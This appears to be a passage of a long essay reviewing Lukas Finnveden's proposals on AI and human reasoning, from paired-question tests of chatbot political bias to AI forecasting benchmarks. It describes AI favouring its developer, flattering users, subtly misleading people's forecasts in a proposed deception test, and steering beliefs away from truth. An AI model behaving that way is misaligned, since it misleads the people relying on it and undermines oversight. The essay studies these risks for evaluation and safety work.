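| Straight only when the answer embarrasses the Democrat | 10 |
| Evasive on both | 10 |

The AI is candid about Republican embarrassments 90% of the time and about Democratic ones 70% of the time. Every sentence it wrote may be true, so a simple accuracy score would miss the difference. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the AI favored neither party, the 60 lopsided pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 10 would occur less than once in a million tries.

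Writing fair pairs is the hard part. If the evidence about the Democratic governors was a little weaker, the AI was right to hedge more. Evaluators could reduce this problem by asking people from both parties to approve each pair before anyone sees the replies. An AI that dodged all 400 questions would also look perfectly balanced, so evaluators have to report the rate of straight answers as well as the gap. Finnveden also accepts that a truthful answer to some questions will inevitably favour one side.

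Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for tools that help people judge what to trust, extends the method to commercial bias. Its "flip tests" change only which company or ideology a position belongs to, and measure whether the AI favours its own developer. Changing the user's apparent opinion instead would test for flattery. Other proposed tests score the AI's stated probabilities against what happens, or penalise hedging that hides what the AI is committing to. A test in "pedantic mode" would extract every claim a careful reader could attribute to the AI and check each one against sources. Forethought suggests varying the methods so that developers can't simply train for the test.

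Companies have started to publish tests like these. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, released a test of political even-handedness built from paired prompts. Outsiders still have reason to repeat a test when a developer grades its own product, but publishing the method at least lets them do so.

### Checking everything else people read

The other four tools in *Design Sketches* would check what people publish as well as what AI says. One would extend community notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts when readers across the political spectrum find the note helpful. AI would write notes for pages across the internet and predict which notes readers would accept, so that a correction could appear before a falsehood spread. Forethought estimates that this would cost roughly one to ten cents per post, or at most a hundredth of a cent per reader for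 a post with a thousand readers.

Another tool would highlight misleading rhetoric and misused citations as a person reads. This costs more because the tool examines every sentence. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per call, that hour uses 3 million tokens. Forethought estimated the cost at a dollar or more, and possibly hundreds of dollars. It would make sense to check a widely read article once and share the result.

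A reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past statements and score the person on whether their facts matched the sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. Forethought expects people with bad scores to attack the tracker, sue its makers or build rival ones. For controversial subjects, it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. That might win over more users, but they could also choose sources that give their favourite politicians good scores, which would defeat the tracker's purpose.

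The most ambitious tool would trace any claim through its citations to the original data and flag sources that only cite one another. Tracing an AI's answer is easy when the system looks up documents before replying, but when it answers from what it learned in training, tracing may require the developer's help, if it is possible at all.

### Institutions and laws

Some of Finnveden's proposals need new organisations, such as a non-partisan government agency that would use the best available AI to advise on policy. The agency would be modelled on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress set up in the 1970s so that it would depend less on the executive branch's budget office, whose director the president appoints. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that the CBO's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed.

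Such an AI agency would make the government less dependent on AI companies' own advisers and on advisers built under the president. Finnveden thinks politicians would be more likely to accept it before anyone knows what it will conclude. The survey of economists suggests that the CBO does good work, but an AI agency would need politicians to believe it even when its advice hurt them. Alternatively, the government could require all the AI it uses to be neutral and honest, and set up a non-partisan body to check.

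Finnveden also suggests a research group outside government, modelled on GiveWell, which recommends charities and publishes its reasoning in enough detail for critics to check. AI could make it practical to research many more topics that thoroughly. Such a group could start small and wouldn't need anyone's permission, so it looks like the easier of the two to try.

Finnveden is less sure about laws. He would consider banning companies from paying an AI developer to make its chatbot more favourable to them, and banning AI from making directly contradictory statements to different audiences. He would also consider requiring political campaigns that use chatbots to cite sources for every claim. He wants people to know when they are talking to a machine, and California already requires this disclosure in some cases.

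The ban on paid bias has become more relevant since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. OpenAI said the advertisements would not influence the answers. A labelled advertisement beside an answer is different from a payment to change the answer, but users can't see whether advertising affects what the chatbot tells them. Flip tests could help by checking whether the chatbot treats a product better when its maker advertises. The ban wouldn't stop a developer from favouring its own products, since nobody has to pay it to do so.

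Finnveden is most worried about laws against false statements by AI. He thinks a ban on blatant falsehoods could be good if regulators judged cases reasonably and set the bar high, but could be very bad if it became "a tool for pushing political agendas".

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order covers government purchases and doesn't ban any speech. But its example of a dogma that models must not favour is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the president's opponents. A rule based on paired questions would be harder to use against one side, because it would hold answers about either side to the same standard.

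### When AI builds the tools

On 1 April 2026 Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt published *AI for AI for Epistemics*, about what changes when AI does more of the work of building epistemic tools. They write that around 2024 the main limit was the quality of the models, but by 2026 it was more often that nobody had put in the effort to build a good tool on top of them. If AI takes over that effort, anyone with enough computing power could build strong tools quickly. They expect the limits then to be computing power, whether people adopt and trust the tools, and whether developers have any standard of truth to build towards.

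Developers can use human judgement as the standard for a while, but it becomes relatively more expensive as AI does everything else. If they use AI as the judge instead, they need some reason to expect its small errors to shrink rather than compound over successive rounds of development.

The lack of a standard leads to what Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt call epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth and nobody notices. This can happen even if the tool isn't seeking power. For example, a developer might reward an AI for explanations that people find clarifying, and end up with an AI that is very good at making people feel they understand, whether or not they do. They worry that people could then make enormous decisions based on mistaken beliefs, such as handing the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious or mistreating conscious digital minds.

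Their other main worry is trust lock-in, where people keep relying on an untrustworthy tool because it came out first. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that only looks neutral, but they think it more likely that a mediocre early product will become popular and then recommend itself over better rivals. They also say that people who lean on AI may lose the habit of thinking critically. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) include the same danger in their evidence review, *AI Epistemic Risks*, and conclude that AI could greatly improve how people reason but that this "will not happen by default".

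Which of the two risks matters more depends on the tool. For tools that track misinformation, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt worry more about lock-in, because whoever people trust to settle what is true has enormous influence. Building such a tool now takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. They lose that advantage once it takes mostly computing power. For AI that does conceptual research, epistemic misalignment is the greater worry, because people are poor judges of whether a new idea clarifies anything.

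Finnveden recommends starting now to collect data that takes human time to produce, such as examples of wise decisions or recordings of researchers' discussions. He wants outsiders to be able to inspect AI tools, so that an audit trail can settle disputes over which tools deserve trust. Ideally, the organisations building these tools would have a lot of money and incentives that match the public interest. Few have both, so those with good incentives but less money could focus on testing other people's tools.

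Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt also want to get some tools into use early, even before the tools are very good. This could cause the lock-in they fear, but they reply that some tool will get an early lead anyway, and that it might be worse if the people who worry about lock-in didn't compete. This is a good reply for a misinformation tracker that others can audit, but a weaker one for conceptual research, where even a careful builder may not be able to tell that their tool is misleading people. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt themselves worry that people could adopt tools for conceptual research too easily.

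### Whether to solve metaphilosophy first

The follow-up credits Wei Dai with raising the concern about bad philosophical foundations. In a comment on the post, Dai asked why it never discussed the need to solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good. He sees no other way to be justifiably confident that the problem has been dealt with, though he did not mean that the world is doomed otherwise.

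One of the post's two authors replied that, between solving metaphilosophy and hoping for luck, people can do many things that each help a little, and that things may turn out fine partly because of that work and partly by luck. Dai objected that company leaders or voters who read the post might not realise how much risk would remain, and asked how large it was. The author gave no figure, but said that readers of an article about a few climate policies don't assume those policies will solve climate change. Dai answered that people already broadly understand the climate problem but not the problem of AI and epistemics, and that a sentence or two of warning would be worthwhile.

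Dai seems right about the warning, which would take almost no effort. It is harder to say whether solving metaphilosophy would be enough. Finnveden doubted it, because people might not care about good philosophy even if someone worked out how to do it. Dai shares this worry but thinks a solution would help, just as a better understanding of mathematics and science led more people to care about doing them well. Finnveden thought that slowing AI development, including by a global pause, would probably help, but that even a very long pause would not make the risk very low.

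Dai has also explained why he doesn't expect human supervision to fill the gap. Philosophical arguments branch into objections and replies with no obvious end, and philosophers who have read the same ones still disagree. AI could extend the branches much further, but it might pursue the wrong ones or produce more than anyone could read. Many people facing urgent decisions would be tempted to let the AI decide. Dai therefore calls it "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI, even AI that accepts human correction, without either solving metaphilosophy or making AI able to reach correct philosophical conclusions by itself.

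This is a serious problem for checks that rely on people reading an AI's reasoning, because the reader may misjudge an argument even after seeing all of it. It matters much less for a question such as whether a chatbot favours its maker, because a flip test can help answer that without anyone settling what good philosophy is.

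## Forecasting and the other recommended projects

Finnveden expects many of the improvements people can make to AI's reasoning today to be irrelevant within a couple of years. Much of his advice on choosing projects is therefore about finding work that will still matter when transformative AI arrives.

### How Finnveden chooses projects

One danger comes from what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", which is that, over the history of the field, methods that exploit more computing power have tended to beat methods that build in what human experts know. A team could spend a year writing instructions for how a model should think about elections, and next year's model might do as well without them. Finnveden therefore prefers work that gains from more computing power, such as finding ways to generate huge amounts of training data. He also still prefers work that others are neglecting. He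 sees some value even in work that doesn't last, because the people who did it can apply their skills to later models.

Finnveden also wants to show people at AI companies and in governments what is coming. He distinguishes direct strategies, which try to improve AI's reasoning or make its advice trustworthy, from indirect ones, which use demonstrations, tests and arguments to persuade others to invest and prepare. Indirect work is easier because a demonstration can "wake people up" even if its method fails on later models or a richer company soon overtakes the group that built it.

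Finnveden favours the indirect approach only somewhat, because he doubts that a forecasting demonstration would change many minds. People may instead rely on their gut impression of how clever the latest model is, or on how it does on other tasks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by the forecaster Robert de Neufville, gives some support to this doubt. De Neufville withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He cited the models' forecasting results, but also their new ability to solve important open problems in mathematics.

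Finnveden lists six projects:

- benchmarks for forecasting and other ambitious epistemic work
- getting AI to write forecasting questions and later determine the answers
- working out the practical details of past-casting
- starting teams inside AI companies to work on forecasting or similar help
- scalable oversight and related research
- experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth

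Finnveden uses "ambitious" to mean work that could grow into something very valuable, such as flexible help with policy analysis. A tool that only finds and combines medical trials would be too narrow.

Finnveden wants teams inside AI companies partly because company staff will make some of the decisions he cares about most, and tools tend to be better when their builders work closely with users. Insiders can also use unreleased models, and outside projects may eventually be unable to compete without them. He worries most that current models are too weak to be much help, or need a lot of tedious work that won't carry over to later ones.

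Finnveden would approach governments later, since he expects them to be harder to work with and would rather improve the tools elsewhere first. He holds this view weakly and would be glad if someone who knew governments better tried sooner. His own argument that trust takes years to earn is a reason to start sooner.

### Forecasting at three distances

Finnveden expects the most important forecasting systems to be the first that greatly improve on what people can do alone. He thinks they will move freely between kinds of evidence instead of following a fixed series of steps, and that how they learn will depend on how far ahead they forecast.

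AI can produce almost unlimited practice at forecasting events a few days ahead. One model writes questions about tomorrow's newspaper, another forecasts the answers, and a third reads the newspaper and grades the forecasts. With that much data, a model can learn useful rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

For events one to twelve months away, there are too few outcomes to learn this way. Developers could instead tell copies of a model to reason in different ways, check that they did, and see which did best. They could then train models to use the successful kinds of reasoning.

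For forecasts more than a year ahead, developers can't wait for outcomes to train on. They would have to rely on human judgements of the AI's reasoning, mostly supplied by AIs that imitate those judgements. The judgements would be based on what worked in shorter-term forecasts. Finnveden wants these lessons in a form people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly". If a 100,000-word prompt gives good results and nobody knows why, people can't tell whether it will work for forecasts ten years ahead.

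Even a lesson people understand can fail to carry over to longer-range questions. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, advises its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on things staying as they are. Suppose an alliance has a 2% chance of collapsing in any month. It has an 89% chance of surviving six months (0.98⁶) but only a 9% chance of surviving ten years (0.98¹²⁰). A model that had learned to bet on the status quo would do well on the six-month question and badly on the ten-year one, while a model that had learned to estimate a monthly risk and compound it could answer both.

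Finnveden would also use forecasts one to twelve months ahead to test whether an AI could deceive people. A team would make an AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible and see whether people noticed. If people's forecasts turned out terrible, he would assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about the more distant future.

### Whether AI has caught up with the best forecasters

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If someone gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't, the squared gaps are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09, so the Brier score is their average, 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

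The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that a new round starts every two weeks and that the process is fully automated. Half of each forecaster's score comes from "dataset questions", which software writes from templates and data such as share prices. The other half comes from "market questions" on prediction platforms, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

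The institute converts Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the writer Tim Harford (2026) gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general language models with no special tuning. Even 68.9 is closer to the score for always saying 50% than to a perfect score. A forecaster could get it by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't.

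The claim that AI has caught up comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). So were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, though their lower p-values (0.14 to 0.16) leave more room for a real gap that further questions could reveal. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

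*Not So Fast* is a reply from Good Judgment, a company that supplies clients with superforecasters' predictions. Its main objection is that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute compares them with newer AI forecasts on different questions by adjusting for the questions' difficulty, and admits that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better than individuals.

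Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August had demonstrably beaten the market prices. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A small real advantage could easily go undetected among so many comparisons, but parity between AI systems and superforecasters on these questions may mostly show that both are about as good as the market.

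Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid two of these problems. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability that team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professional team gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A score of zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the series of scores so far.

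| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals gave every outcome that happened an 80% chance, the score for the second quarter of 2025 would correspond to the bots giving those outcomes about 65.5%, and the summer 2026 score to about 79.8%. The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much in most tournaments. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

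Good Judgment's reply cites Metaculus's reports that professionals had led "by a large margin", but the 2026 results have made those reports out of date. Good Judgment is right that these questions are short-term. Those in Metaculus's spring tournament covered events such as Tesla's first-quarter deliveries, and all resolved by May. On questions like these, the best AI systems now seem to forecast about as well as the best people.

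### What the competitions leave out

Someone choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident is if a government delays an AI model's release and how likely if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they expected a better measurement within months.

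Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. For example, governments may delay a model's release mainly when it already looks dangerous. Accidents could then be more common after delays, even if the delays prevent some. To study this problem, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what that change causes. However, skill at the game may not carry over to real politics.

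Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, in 2026. AI then solved one. This record is a serious problem for Finnveden, who mainly hopes that good forecasts will help people avoid an AI takeover.

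No competition can yet show how well current models forecast ten years ahead, so Finnveden wants to test them on past events.

### Learning from the past

In the simplest form of past-casting, researchers ask a model about events after its training data ends. To forecast well, the model also needs news from the time, but web pages change, so an article dated March may include a sentence someone added in June. Finnveden suggests dating pages by looking for them in older copies of the web, checking their metadata, or having an AI guess their dates, and comparing the methods with one another. Dating a page too late is fairly harmless because the model just has less to read, but dating one too early may give it the answer.

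One research group Finnveden cites avoided the problem by using only a few websites whose dates are easy to establish, which excluded most of the web. Other researchers have been less careful. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, describes a system that seemed slightly better than a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The result did not hold on other questions, and the system may have used articles published after the events. Telling a model to answer as if it had no information about the outcome doesn't work either. One experiment found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models given that instruction and models that actually lacked the information.

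Strict past-casting has been more useful. The company Lightning Rod used it to train a fairly small model, Foresight-32B, which got a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions it hadn't trained on. A much larger model without that training got 0.211. Mantic, another forecasting company, trained an open model on past questions until it was about as good as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Automatic question writing has become popular too. In a survey of people who build bots for Metaculus's tournaments, 54% said they found a set of short-term, automatically generated questions valuable for improving their bots. Finnveden worried in 2024 that models might not yet be good enough to make automatic question writing easy. These results support his choice of projects that turn computing power into training data, although according to the synthesis, no open model trained this way had matched the best general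 models.

For longer forecasts, Finnveden would like a capable model trained on nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Developers could get many such models by training on text in chronological order and saving a copy at each date. A copy from 1990 could then forecast the 1990s. But developers normally mix text from all periods, and nobody knew whether training in strict order would make a model worse. Finnveden thought it might even help, because a model can rely less on memory when each new text is later than everything it was trained on before.

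Repetition is another difficulty, because developers may want to train a model on the same text several times, ideally spread through training. In chronological training, all the repeats of a 1990 newspaper would have to come before any text from 1991. A company must also commit to the order before a very expensive training run begins, so Finnveden wanted small trials first. In 2025 a LessWrong reader who had found little research on these questions asked whether anyone had pursued them, and Finnveden replied that he didn't know of any work.

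Some relevant work exists on small models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on text from before 2000 and then on each later year in turn. They matched or beat older models such as BERT on language tests, so training in chronological order doesn't ruin a small model, though it could still make a large one somewhat worse. Late in 2025, a group led from the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of small models with training cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946.

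Going back much further would require a lot of AI-written text, because too little real text survives. Information about the present could easily slip into that text, since the AI writing it would have been trained on recent data.

### Specialised systems and general models

Finnveden warned that better general models might make specialised forecasting work obsolete. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a specialised AI forecaster is usually a general model inside a scaffold. The scaffold is a program that guides the model through a long process of research.

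At first the scaffolds added little. Metaculus enters simple bots that give various general models the same short prompt, and one that used OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in early 2025. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat simple ones by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so this lead equalled roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. By spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten. In November 2026 Alexander estimated the scaffolds' lead at about six months.

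Finnveden was right that a particular improvement soon loses its value. But general models haven't overtaken the specialists, who can put each new model into their scaffolds. Even a six-month lead suits an indirect strategy, since it lets people see what general models will soon be able to do. The leading systems also look less flexible than the ones he pictured. Cassi's, for example, still works through fixed stages, from writing smaller questions to combining several models' forecasts.

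### Who uses the forecasts

Forecasting with careful probabilities never became common among professionals. Finnveden guesses that it is useful, but not enough for a skilled forecaster to outdo people with experience in the field, and that professions change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because people already measure AI with numbers, and because AI will eventually have so many other advantages that professionals will have to use it.

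AI forecasts have become cheap and plentiful. A team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, while the makers of the best bots in one tournament spent about $1.40 per question. The number of bots in Metaculus's tournament rose from 173 in spring 2026 to 274 in summer. One company founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market, though founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, now publishes forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts, as in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

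It is harder to find decisions that these forecasts have changed. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, by someone decision-makers pay to think about the future, argues that making forecasts faster and more accurate won't make them useful to such people. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* estimates that today's accurate market forecasts have close to zero impact. It argues that forecasts need reasoning prominent and convincing enough to change the minds of people with a lot staked on the opposite view. Harford notes another loss when people delegate forecasting. Much of its value can come from making experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together, which an AI's finished number doesn't do.

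Finnveden seems to have been right that AI forecasting would spread more easily, at least among companies and enthusiasts. It is less clear whether the people he most wants to reach use it. xAI and Google DeepMind have entered systems in ForecastBench, but this doesn't show that their leaders consult the forecasts.

Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) raises the possibility that a company misled military commands about its ability to predict global events. Before buying a company's forecasting system, a government could ask the company to enter it in a public tournament, although this wouldn't test forecasts that depend on secret information.
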